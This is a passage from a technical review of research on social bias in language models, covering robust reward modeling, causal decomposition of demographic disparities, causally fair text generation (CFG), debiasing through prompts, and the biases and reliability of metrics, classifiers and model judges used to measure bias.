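Crome's picks won about twice as often as they lost, a substantial advantage if GPT-4 does not share the same preferences for length and format. Excluding ties, Crome won 67% of comparisons at both N = 4 and N = 32. Its number of wins grew because ties became less common, probably because two reward models agree less often when choosing from a larger set. The table therefore does not support the paper's interpretation that the additional wins are evidence of Crome's resistance to rare misleading features, which are more likely to turn up among 32 answers than among 4.

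*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also strengthens a relevant signal instead of removing irrelevant ones. It measures how well an answer fits the intention behind the prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the answer, then uses this measure to train the reward model. The measure does not establish that an answer is correct, since a wrong answer can still be on topic. The method raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

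Ties also work without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the generator learns from the comparisons directly, and its implicit score for an answer depends on how much more likely the answer has become during training. Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant features, and let each answer win half the time. The push that a tie gives to the model is proportional to

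tanh(m/2)

where m is the difference between the two implicit scores. A tie that the model already scores equally has no effect, so it makes sense to train on the ties with the largest differences. Finding these only requires running the model on each pair.

Choosing ties by score difference gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random in two tasks with a 1-billion-parameter language model. In one task, the model chose between two hotels, and features such as the building's age predicted the better hotel in training but the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by score difference and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In the other task, the safer of two answers usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

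The researchers had planted these correlations themselves, so they knew exactly what to change to make a tie, meaning two responses of equal quality. Ties are much harder to construct for length or flattery in real answers. Both tasks also measure only which of two given responses the model favours, not how many emojis it would use in its own answer.

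## Choosing which causal pathways a generated text may reflect

The methods described so far treat each feature as either relevant or irrelevant, and try to remove all influence of the irrelevant ones. Differences between groups of people are harder to classify this way because a single difference can have several causes. In a 2023 US health survey, diabetes was about 3 percentage points more common among Black and Hispanic adults than among White adults. Income and exercise explain part of this gap, while age made it smaller, because the Black and Hispanic respondents were younger on average. Someone generating synthetic patient histories may want them to reflect some of these causes and not others.

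### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, splits such a gap using a causal diagram with four parts: a protected attribute X (here race), background variables Z (age and sex), mediators W (education, income, body mass index and exercise) and an outcome Y (diabetes). The gap then has three components:

- The *direct effect* is the part that does not pass through any of the listed mediators. It adds 5.7 percentage points.
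- The *indirect effect* is the part that passes through the mediators. It adds 2.7 points.
- The *spurious effect* is the part that comes from background variables associated with race. It subtracts 5.2 points, because the Black and Hispanic respondents were younger and younger people have diabetes less often.

The sum is 3.2 points. Calling this part of the gap a "spurious effect" means only that race did not cause it. The name is unfortunate because it is easily confused with "spurious correlation", but age does affect the risk of diabetes, and the groups did differ in age. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that spurious effects lie causally before the protected attribute, while direct and indirect effects come after it.

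Formally, let x₀ be the reference group (White respondents) and x₁ the other group. Write y with a subscript for the outcome after an intervention, so that y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome if someone's race were x₁ but their education, income and so on stayed as they would be under x₀. The three components are

direct = P(y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(y(x₀) | x₀)

indirect = P(y(x₁) | x₀) − P(y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀)

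spurious = P(y(x₁) | x₁) − P(y(x₁) | x₀)

The calculation starts with White respondents as they are. It changes race along the direct path, then lets the mediators change too, and finally replaces these respondents with people who actually belong to the other group. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the full gap P(y | x₁) − P(y | x₀). This assumes that changing a person's race while leaving their background alone is a meaningful intervention, which some critics dispute.

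The split depends on the diagram. If nobody had recorded exercise, its contribution would count as part of the direct effect, so a large direct effect does not prove discrimination. Removing one component can also widen the gap. For example, removing only the spurious effect from the stories would increase the diabetes gap from 3.2 points to 8.4.

### What untreated models do to these effects

A classifier that predicts diabetes receives people's real ages and incomes and supplies only the outcome. A generator asked for a patient's story may also invent the income, the exercise habits and even the age. Plečko therefore replaced people's real values with the model's in stages, first the outcome alone, then the mediators as well, and finally everything. A second language model extracted the values from the stories.

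Plečko tested ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on diabetes, monthly marijuana use and low salary, which gave 27 effects per model. Depending on the model, 7% to 44% of these effects were in the opposite direction to the real effect, and 15% to 44% were in the right direction but too large. These categories don't account for sampling error, so some of the smaller deviations may be noise.

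Two of the reversals were statistically clear. Along the direct path, real Black and Hispanic respondents used marijuana 3.8 points less often than White respondents, but when Gemma 3 27B generated the mediators and the outcome, they used it 4.3 points more often. Qwen 3.5 27B changed the indirect effect on diabetes from +2.7 to −6.3. A developer who assumes that models exaggerate real disparities would correct Qwen's diabetes estimate in the wrong direction.

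### Business necessity

US employment law allows some disparities between groups. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, workers can challenge a policy that harms one group more than another, even if the policy mentions no group. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the usual procedure. The workers show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer can respond with a *business necessity* defence, arguing that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The workers can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

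Causal researchers translate legal rules on discrimination into rules about causal pathways. According to *Mind the Gap* (2024), the ban on treating people differently because of their group corresponds to a ban on direct effects, while the rule on disparities between groups can cover direct, indirect and spurious effects. Business necessity exempts variables that correlate with the protected attribute but are relevant to the business. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) requires every pathway without such an exemption to have no effect.

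A variable can deserve an exemption in one task but not in another. Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) give the example of physical strength in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*. An employer may reasonably consider strength when hiring for a physical job, but perhaps it should not give men an advantage in admission to an athletics training programme.

A court considers whether a less harmful policy would do, whereas the causal version of the test depends only on which variables the user has exempted. The legal standard is also in dispute. Knappenberger reports that in June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on such disparities were unconstitutional and that employers should only have to show that a practice is useful for a valid purpose. Under that reading, far more pathways would qualify. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*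 reports that the agency responsible for the guidelines has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them.

### A story about a 40-year-old woman

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes a method, CFG, that lets a user keep some causal pathways and remove others. In the paper's example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test an employment-support service. She asks for a story about "a 40-year-old person recorded as female", including education, employment status and salary. She doesn't want sex to directly affect employment or salary, but accepts differences that come from education. CFG handles the request in five steps.

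1. *Concept extraction.* A language model lists the variables in the request and separates those the user supplied (sex and age) from those the story must contain (education, employment and salary). On 100 test prompts, the best of four models scored 94.3 out of 100 (F1) for recovering the variables with their values.
2. *Fitting to census data.* CFG estimates how education, employment and salary are jointly distributed among people of each sex and age, using the American Community Survey. The preferred estimator gives every real record a weight according to how relevant it is to the request.
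3. *Causal diagram.* The diagram comes from a stored collection or from a language model. Here sex and age influence education, employment and salary, and each of these three influences the ones after it.
4. *Removal of the chosen effects.* The analyst puts education in the business-necessity set. A path from sex to salary may stay if it contains at least one variable from this set. This keeps sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary, but not sex → salary or sex → employment → salary. CFG then alters the census records so that the forbidden paths have no effect.
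5. *Sampling and writing.* CFG draws one complete record from the altered data for a 40-year-old woman and gives it to the language model as fixed facts for the story. It checks whether the story contains them and, if necessary, asks again.

Step 4 uses the method of Plečko and Meinshausen, which preserves a person's rank. Suppose a woman has a bachelor's degree and a full-time job, and earns more than 60% of the women of her age with the same degree and job. Her degree stays the same because education is exempt. The method changes her salary to the amount that exceeds the salaries of 60% of comparable men. It adjusts her employment in the same way before her salary, because employment comes earlier in the diagram.

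Nobody can verify the assumption that this particular woman would have held the same rank among men. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that if the assumption is wrong, the two groups' distributions still match, although an individual's altered value may be wrong. The match between groups is what matters when the applicants are invented.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the case in which the user exempts nothing and removes every effect of the protected attribute on the generated attributes. For any sex x, background z and record y,

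P_fair(y | x, z) = P_real(y | x₀, z)

where x₀ is the reference group, here men. In words, the education, job and salary of a 40-year-old woman in a story follow the distribution for 40-year-old men in the census. Counterfactual data augmentation, by contrast, gave both groups the average of their rates. Equality alone does not determine which common distribution to use, and CFG settles the question by choosing the reference group's.

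The guarantee holds separately for each age. If users mostly request stories about young women and older men, the collection will still show a salary gap between the sexes. In a test where the prompts supplied sex and age, Okanović and colleagues had to adjust the ages in the prompts to remove the spurious effect. CFG cannot change the age when a user wants a story about someone aged 40.

A user can also ask for the cause given its effects, for instance the sex of a 40-year-old who has a bachelor's degree, works full-time and earns $52,000. CFG first removes the effect of sex on these attributes, then looks up people who have them. Suppose the data contain 50 men and 50 women aged 40, and 20 of the men and 10 of the women earn at least $100,000. Women are then 10 of the 30 people with such a salary. After the removal, 20 women earn that much, so women are 20 of 40, the same share as among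 all people aged 40, and salary no longer helps predict sex. This would make guesses about real people less accurate, but the aim here is to invent people without the stereotype.

Requests that supply some of the effects are harder to handle. If the user states a woman's real education and asks only for her salary, her education may already reflect a disparity that the user wanted to remove. CFG would then have to either change a fact the user supplied or combine her real education with a salary from the altered population. It is therefore much better suited to describing invented people than to summarizing real files.

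### Four models, three surveys and a synthetic population

Okanović and colleagues tested CFG with Qwen3-4B, Llama 3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4-31B. They used surveys on drug use, health and employment, and a synthetic population whose causal effects they knew because they had written its rules. Each source supplied 8,192 records. A language model again extracted the attributes from the stories.

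The first test was whether CFG could reproduce the real disparities with no effects removed. With Llama 3-8B, its error in the total gap for intermediate outcomes, such as income in the drug survey, averaged 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for plain prompting and 6.9 when the prompt included the correct probabilities. The model did not follow those probabilities when it chose values, whereas CFG made the choice outside the model.

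Removing all effects, with no exemptions, nearly eliminated the gaps. The table gives average sizes in percentage points, ignoring direction, so the components need not add up to the total.

| | Intermediate outcomes, reference population | Intermediate outcomes, CFG | Final outcomes, reference population | Final outcomes, CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gap | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |
| Direct effect | 5.59 | 0.69 | 6.82 | 0.40 |
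| Indirect effect | 3.33 | 0.40 | 2.62 | 0.20 |
| Spurious effect | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.07 |

In all 20 comparisons (five outcomes for each of four models), the total gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But with about 8,000 stories per comparison, a true gap of one or two points could easily go undetected. The starting figure of 8.65 describes the reference populations, not the stories the untreated models wrote. Since untreated models can exaggerate or reverse a real gap, the fall from 8.65 to 0.64 does not measure how much CFG improved them.

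The close agreement between the four models is unsurprising, because none of them chose the attributes. Each model had to copy a given record into a story, and the values read off the stories matched the record in 98.7% to 100% of cases. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the altered data have no gap and that language models can follow a short list of facts.

Removing every pathway does not require most of this method. The theorem implies that one could draw a 40-year-old man's record from the census and write the story about a woman. CFG is more useful when some pathways are kept, but the evidence for this is limited to one test, which concerned salary in the synthetic population and exempted education from removal. Removing the other pathways reduced the total gap from 9.27 to 4.15 points, and the remaining gap plausibly comes from education.

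This test gave another unexpected result when the researchers removed only the indirect effects that bypass education. The indirect effect should have shrunk, because the synthetic population includes one such path, sex → employment → salary, but it rose from 6.96 to 7.26 points. Okanović and colleagues attribute what remained to the exempt paths, but those paths made up only part of the original effect. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate permitted effects from ones the method failed to remove.

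### What the record leaves open

The theorem covers only the attributes that CFG samples. In one example, the record described a woman aged 60 to 74 with some college education, a part-time job and a salary below $25,000. The model named her Martha, made her a library assistant who loves gardening, and wrote that the job "brings her great joy". None of these details came from the record. Given a man with an otherwise identical record, the model might have made him a security guard who resents his short hours, and the measured gap would still be zero.

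Okanović and colleagues accept that removing the measured effects does not guarantee a story without stereotypes. They did not compare the details that the record leaves open in stories about men and women. One could do so by giving the model each record twice, changing only the sex. Adding occupation to the record would control the choice of "library assistant", but no list of attributes can cover tone and plot.

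CFG also needs data on the right population. A national survey is a reasonable source for invented job applicants. For borrowers in court, the available records cover only disputes that someone chose to bring, so CFG would treat the effects of that selection as facts about the population.

People must also agree on the causal diagram. When Okanović and colleagues asked language models to reconstruct 12 reference diagrams, ChatGPT 6 Astra matched the reference in 85% of attempts and the best open model did so in 60%. Some of the mismatches were legitimate disagreements. In one reference diagram for content moderation, a message's content is an effect of the author's language, but Astra sometimes made it a background variable. A difference in content is an indirect effect in the reference diagram and a spurious effect in Astra's, so the same instruction removes different effects depending on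 the diagram.

Another limitation is that CFG keeps or removes the influence of all background variables together, so a user cannot currently keep the effect of age while removing that of region. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes a case in which using one background variable is acceptable but using another is discriminatory, so a single figure for the spurious effect is not enough.

### Blocking pathways with a prompt

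Changing the prompt takes much less work than CFG, which needs a survey, a fitted model and several decisions from the user. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers a causal account of why changing the prompt might work. It attributes the link between gender and occupation in training text to selection, because writers pair "CEO" with men and "secretary" with women more often than they would without stereotypes. In this account, a prompt acts as a second selection that can cancel the first.

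Suppose a collection mentions 40 male and 10 female drivers, and 10 male and 40 female teachers. Keeping a quarter of the male drivers and female teachers, and all of the others, leaves 10 of each and no association between gender and occupation. A prompt cannot delete training texts, but Li and colleagues assume that a well-trained model given the instruction answers as if texts had been selected in this way.

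Gender information can reach the answer through text that mentions gender, or through seemingly neutral facts that the model associates with a gender. Li and colleagues propose three strategies, which they illustrate with a sentence about a driver who offers a teacher a lift, "but she had an accident on the way":

- *Start from a gender-free fact.* The prompt first asks whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident, and includes the answer when asking who "she" is.
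- *Counteract the selection.* The prompt tells the model to assume that men and women are equally common in both occupations.
- *Discourage the use of gender.* The prompt tells the model not to use gender information.

The decision is provably independent of gender if all three strategies fully achieve their aims. The proof adds little, since the aims themselves require that neither route to the answer carries information about gender. Experiments are needed to test whether a prompt achieves those aims.

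The main experiment used WinoBias, a set of sentences like the one above in which the pronoun fits or contradicts the stereotype. The combined prompt used the first two strategies. The table gives accuracy on the harder sentences, which require knowledge of the world. The first model is a GPT-3.5 version that Li and colleagues used in place of GPT-3.

| | Plain question: fits stereotype | Plain question: contradicts it | Combined prompt: fits stereotype | Combined prompt: contradicts it |
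|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 79.2 | 43.0 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.0 | 63.0 | 84.7 | 72.7 |
| Claude 2 | 92.1 | 67.6 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4 | 98.0 | 82.5 | 96.7 | 94.6 |

GPT-4 improved by 12 points on the sentences that contradict the stereotype and lost only one point on those that match it. Claude 2's gap shrank from 24.6 points to 1.1, but mostly because it lost 17 points on the stereotypical sentences. It had often answered the gender-free question wrongly, and the prompt carried that mistake into the final answer.

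Merely telling Claude 2 not to use gender left a gap of 27.8 points, slightly more than with the plain question. Adding this instruction to the other two strategies reduced the gap only from 1.1 to 1.0, although accuracy rose by almost five points on both kinds of sentence. The gender-free question therefore seems to account for most of the reduction in the gap. An ablation with GPT-4 supports this, since the equal-numbers instruction alone gave about the same results as the plain question.

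A second benchmark, BBQ, tests whether models follow a stereotype even when the context contains enough information to answer. Asking GPT-4 about "Person X" and "Person Y" first, then telling it to ignore the social category, raised accuracy on questions about religion from 74.2% to 97.7%. Including eight worked examples in the prompt raised it to 93.0%. A third benchmark consists of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Asking first without the demographic details reduced the differences between groups more than warnings alone did. No prompt eliminated these differences, and all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

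*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, *front-door adjustment*, which treats the model's written reasoning as a mediator between prompt and answer. It estimates how the prompt affects the reasoning and how the reasoning affects the answer, then combines the two estimates. This can handle an unobserved confounder, but only if the prompt influences the answer entirely through the written reasoning. That condition would fail if the model's answer were already determined before it wrote its reasoning.

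Prompting also offers less choice of pathways than CFG. Li and colleagues recognise that gender may be relevant, for example in medical treatment, but they define an unbiased decision as one that is independent of the social category. None of their prompts blocks gender's direct effect while keeping its effect through education. Their most effective strategy needs a gender-free question with a correct answer. A request for a 40-year-old woman's life story has no correct answer, because many salaries would be plausible and bias appears only in the distribution over many stories. Okanović and colleagues compared CFG with prompts that aim for realistic stories, but not with prompts that ask the model to ignore sex, so it remains unknown how close an instruction alone would come to CFG's results.

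## Turning bias in a text into a number

Okanović and colleagues could compare the salaries in their stories, but most biased text contains no such figures. Researchers then have to turn the wording itself into a number, commonly with overlap scores, classifiers, model judges or human raters. Each of these methods has errors that can look like bias or hide it.

### A judgment without its "not"

ROUGE and BLEU compare a generated text with a reference, such as the opinion the court really wrote. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n). BLEU takes the shares p₁ to p₄ of the generated text's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference:

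BLEU = B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

where B is a penalty for being shorter than the reference. Suppose the court wrote, "The court holds that defendant C is not liable for the debt and the interest."

| Generated sentence | Decision | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court holds that defendant C is liable for the debt and the interest. | Reversed | 97 | 81 |
| C owes the lender nothing. | Correct | 20 | 0 |

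The first sentence omits only the word "not" from the 15-word reference, so its ROUGE-L is 28/29, or about 96.6 out of 100. Omitting the same word from a 200-word opinion would give a ROUGE-L of about 99.7.

BERTScore was meant to recognise paraphrases. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and the metric pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This raises the second sentence's score but does little to penalise the first. If 14 words matched perfectly and the best match for "not" had a similarity of 0.6, the reversed judgment would score 98.6. In practice, the missing word would also slightly change the numbers for the other words.

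A BERTScore is also hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated text would score. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RECOM* with 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question, and the researchers compared the answers with people's replies. They then repeated the comparison using answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

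| | Real answers, range over five models | Answers to a different question |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words only | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |
| BERTScore | 85.3–86.6 | 84.3 |
| Cosine similarity of whole texts | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |

The BERTScore of 86 here was only about two points higher than the score for answering the wrong question, so it isn't strong evidence of close agreement. The BERTScores of AC-NLG and PGN would need their own baseline.

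Cosine similarity, which compares one list of numbers per text, separated real answers from random ones far better but gave all five models nearly the same score. The precision part of BERTScore seemed to rank the models, with differences of up to 0.63 standard deviations. But the ranking followed answer length almost exactly, from shortest to longest, and once Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for length, the largest difference was 0.09. No human rated the answers, so the models may be about equally good, but even then the apparent ranking was misleading.

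### Stereotypes inside the metric

BERTScore can also add its own social bias to a measurement. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tested this with references such as "The CEO helped the nurse because the nurse needed help". Two candidate sentences replaced the second "the nurse" with "she" or "he". The reference doesn't state the nurse's gender, so both candidates should score the same. On a scale from the lowest score in the test (0) to the highest (100), the sentence with "she" scored 72.5 and the one with "he" scored 53.4.

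The paper defines a metric's bias as the average size of this difference over N pairs:

Bias = (1/N) Σ |S₁ − S₂|

where S₁ and S₂ are the scores of the two candidates. Over 396 gender pairs, the bias was between 7 and 21 points for five metrics that use language models, and below 1.3 points for five that count matching words or characters. The formula ignores direction, so a metric that favoured "she" and "he" at random would also look biased. The printed examples do follow the stereotypes, though, and in one of them the cause is visible. A related metric, MoverScore, paired "she" with "nurse" but could find no better partner for "he" than "the". A developer who chooses the generator with the best BERTScore may therefore choose the one that assumes nurses are women.

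Some metrics instead score a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. These metrics have a *likelihood bias*. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) measures this bias as the correlation between a sentence's probability and how much higher the metric rates it than people do. Stereotypical sentences are often probable, so these metrics may also give them higher scores.

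### Word lists and classifiers

Other methods score a text without a reference. The simplest count words from a list. *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used one that scores a text with p positive and n negative words as p/(p + n), or 0.5 if it has neither. The list contains no names, countries or occupations, so mentioning one cannot change the score. But the method counts "not kind" as positive. It classified 69.6% of a standard set of film-review sentences correctly, compared with 92.7% for a classifier built on BERT.

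Even perfect sentiment scores would miss some bias. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduced regard, which Gadhia and colleagues later applied to OLMo's stories. A sentence about a kind man who died alone has negative sentiment but positive regard for the man. The reverse is true of a sentence about a pimp with a happy friend. When people labelled text from early language models for both properties, the labels correlated at 0.95 in sentences about a person's reputation but only at 0.70 in sentences about occupations. For occupations, the correlation between regard and an automatic tool's sentiment scores was only 0.54.

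Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier on only 212 sentences. Its accuracy was about 79% on a test set of 30 sentences, so each sentence changed the score by more than three percentage points. This showed that a program could learn the concept, but it was a weak basis for measuring small differences between groups.

A classifier is itself a product of data with spurious correlations. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, cite studies in which features of African American English correlated with human labels of toxicity, and classifiers flagged that dialect as offensive up to twice as often. Such an error passes directly into a measurement of a generator. If a share t of the texts about a group is toxic, and the classifier flags a share h of the toxic texts and a share f of the harmless ones, then the measured rate is

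m = h · t + f · (1 − t)

Suppose 5% of a generator's texts about each of two groups are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of these. It also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless texts about the first group and 12% of those about the second. The measured rates are then 6.4% and 15.9%, a gap of 9.5 points, even though the true rates are equal. Errors in the other direction could hide a real gap of the same size.

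Detecting this problem requires checking the classifier's errors separately for each group, because its overall accuracy would not reveal it. Hiding the group before scoring partly fixes the problem. Sheng and colleagues replaced phrases such as "the woman" with "XYZ" so that their annotators would judge only what the text said about the person. This works less well if the rest of the text reveals the group, for example by mentioning pregnancy.

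### Comparing whole distributions

One negative sentence about an accountant proves nothing about a generator. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 continuations of each prompt, changed only the occupation, the country or the name, and compared the two sets of sentiment scores. Their measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁ = average over all thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

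S is the sentiment of a continuation of the original prompt, and S′ is the sentiment of a continuation of the changed prompt. The formula measures how much the share of positive texts differs between the two prompts, averaged over every possible dividing line between negative and positive text.

For example, four continuations about a nurse might all score 0.5, while four about a surgeon score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both sets average 0.5, so comparing averages would show no bias. But for every threshold between 0.1 and 0.9, the shares of continuations scoring above it differ by one half, which gives W₁ = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For GPT-2's continuations of a sentence about a friend, the distance between "baker" and "accountant" was 0.13, and the texts about bakers were more positive.

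Huang and colleagues measure what they call individual fairness by averaging this distance over ten prompts and all pairs of occupations. Their group measure compares the scores for each group with those for all groups together. To guard against a biased classifier, they repeat the measurements with a commercial classifier from Google, the BERT classifier and the word list. The scores from these correlate with human sentiment ratings at 0.75, 0.79 and 0.67, respectively.

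The distance has no sign, so it does not show which group fares worse. It also covers only the property that the classifier scores. If that property is sentiment, a story about a surgeon and a story about a receptionist can score the same. A generator can also achieve a low distance by ignoring the prompt. One of the debiasing methods in the paper made the model's internal representations of the two prompts more similar. At the method's strongest setting, the share of continuations that mentioned the occupation fell from 9.9% to 1.8% in a model trained on news.

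### What a model judge can read

A model judge can follow instructions about what counts as bias and compare several long answers at once. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used both abilities in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. In one of their questions, a start-up founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the company among three founders. Grok-4 proposed 40% and final authority over key decisions for a male founder, but an equal 33% split and a role in team building for a female one. A sentiment classifier would not detect a problem in either email.

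Their judge, GPT-5-mini, receives three answers for each version of a question. It gives scores from 1 to 5 for the strength of the bias, for how relevant the attribute is to the question, and for how openly the answers acknowledge the bias. It also records whether the model refused to answer for some groups. The combined score is

bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgment)/5 × (1 − refusal/2)

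If the bias is 4 and the other factors are at their lowest, the result is 4. If acknowledgment rises to 5 because the answers discuss the stereotype openly, the result falls to 0.8. A toxicity or sentiment classifier cannot distinguish repeating a stereotype from warning about it.

On 407 questions about sex, race and religion, the average bias scores of nine models ranged from 1.41 to 1.95. The scores from the judge, GPT-5-mini, correlated with those of 47 human participants, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave similar scores to the same answers. However, GPT-5-mini also generated the questions, and the researchers kept only those for which it detected bias in the answers of six other models. A kind of bias that GPT-5-mini cannot detect would therefore never enter the benchmark, and using a second judge afterwards would not reveal the omission. Because of this selection, the scores also do not estimate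 how often users encounter bias in ordinary questions.

### Judges that react to spelling

Ryu and colleagues tested whether judges report bias that is not there. They took 3,822 answers to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and had a judge decide whether each answer blamed the first person, the second or neither. They then added typos to roughly a quarter of the words and repeated the test.

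| Judge | "Neither" became a named person | A named person became "neither" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The paper's explanation is that a judge must take in the whole text to recognize that an answer blames nobody, whereas a single surviving name may be enough to suggest that it blames someone. The asymmetry nearly disappears in the strongest judge, which fits this explanation. Informal spelling had a similar effect. When several kinds of noise were combined, the extra verdicts of bias were most common for religion and disability and least common for gender.

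The experiment does not show that the judges applied stereotypes, because Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the person blamed was the one a stereotype would suggest. A weak judge may only have matched a misspelt name to one of the options. Either way, the result is a problem for measuring bias. If people in one group write more informally and a generator imitates their style, a weak judge could rate the texts for that group as more biased.

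### Tracing and correcting a judge's bias

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the judges. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added cues that should not affect the judges' scores, which ran from 1 to 10. For example, they might attribute an answer to GPT-4 in one version and GPT-2 in another. Other cues concerned length, tone, citations, claims of careful revision, the author's social group and the opinions of earlier reviewers.

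Unfavourable cues lowered the average score given by each of the seven judges, by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. Favourable cues had little effect on average. Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores most, by 1.56 points, in response to a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. Whether this is a bias depends on the task, because a person might reasonably treat such a note as evidence if it were true.

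For three open models, Xu and colleagues recorded the *hidden state*, the list of numbers that a layer of the model passes on, for the same answer with and without a cue. The difference between the two states pointed in a fairly consistent direction v for each type of cue. They then altered the hidden state h directly:

h′ = h + α · v

Adding the direction to the state for an answer without the cue lowered the answer's score, as adding the cue would have. Subtracting it from the state for an answer with the cue returned the score to near its original level. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect, which is good evidence that the direction influences the score and is not just a by-product.

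It is less certain that each direction represents one particular bias. When the researchers used the direction for a different cue, the effect was only 2 to 2.5 times smaller, and still about 3 to 4.5 times that of a random direction. The directions may partly represent a general tendency to score lower. The researchers also point out that the judge may reach the same biased score in other ways.

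The directions also helped predict when an unfavourable cue would lower a score. A simple linear model that used them achieved an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Someone running a judge could send the predicted cases to a human, but only with access to the judge's hidden states.

CaLLM, a method from *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), needs only the judge's stated confidence. A judge compares two answers and gives a probability f that people would prefer the first one. Let Y be 1 if they did and 0 if not. The judge's bias for a group of comparisons g is the largest value, over all levels of confidence, of

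|average of (Y − f) within group g at that level of confidence|

Suppose the first answer is much longer than the second in 100 comparisons, and each time the judge assigns an 80% probability to people preferring the first. If people preferred it in only 60 of those comparisons, the bias is 0.2, and lowering the judge's confidence to 60% for such pairs corrects it. *Multicalibration* makes such corrections for many overlapping groups at once. CaLLM searches for the groups itself, using the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ.

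The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons. The median error fell by 64% for position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears), 60% for length bias and 46% for family bias (favouring answers from related models). CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 tests, and the three exceptions were all in the two smallest datasets. The judge's agreement with human preferences rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which groups CaLLM should check reduced the length error by about another third.

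CaLLM learns from human labels, which most of the bias-specific methods in the main comparison don't use, so some of its advantage comes from having more information. It also beat simpler calibration methods that used the same labels. More importantly for social bias, the labels define what counts as correct, as they do for reward models. If people mark down answers in a certain dialect, CaLLM adjusts the judge to do the same. None of the reported tests measured bias against groups of people.

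### How well people agree

Researchers usually validate classifiers and judges against human raters, who often disagree. Sheng and colleagues had three people label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative for regard and for sentiment. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), which tests for social bias over several turns of conversation, reports an agreement score of 0.79 between a model judge and the majority of its annotators. The annotators then reviewed the cases where they had disagreed with the judge, with its labels and reasons shown. Counting the judge's labels they now found acceptable as agreement raised the score to 0.97. Many of these cases may have had more than one defensible answer, but the annotators may also have deferred to a fluent justification.

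Judges sometimes agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found this for ratings of how helpful and how technical an answer was, and attributes it to how agreement was measured. The researchers compared the judge with the average of three human scores, which partly cancels out individual quirks, but each person with only one other person. The judge's correlations with the human average were still only 0.42 and 0.56.

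Agreement was higher in *AccessEval* (2025), a benchmark for disability bias, where three judges' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.86. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a judge agreed with people about stereotypes almost as closely as two people agreed with each other, but those two people were authors of the paper and labelled only 150 responses. Checks of this size can confirm that a judge can do the task, but they are too small to show whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. A judge's ratings can correlate well with people's overall and still be wrong about one group.

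Researchers use model judges anyway because they cost less than human raters. For the 134 questions about religion, Staab and colleagues collected three answers for each of four religions, or 1,608 answers per model, and most models averaged more than 300 words per answer. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 32 hours just to read one model's answers. At $15 an hour, that comes to roughly $480 per rater, compared with about $0.30 for the model judge.

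### Harms that no single text shows

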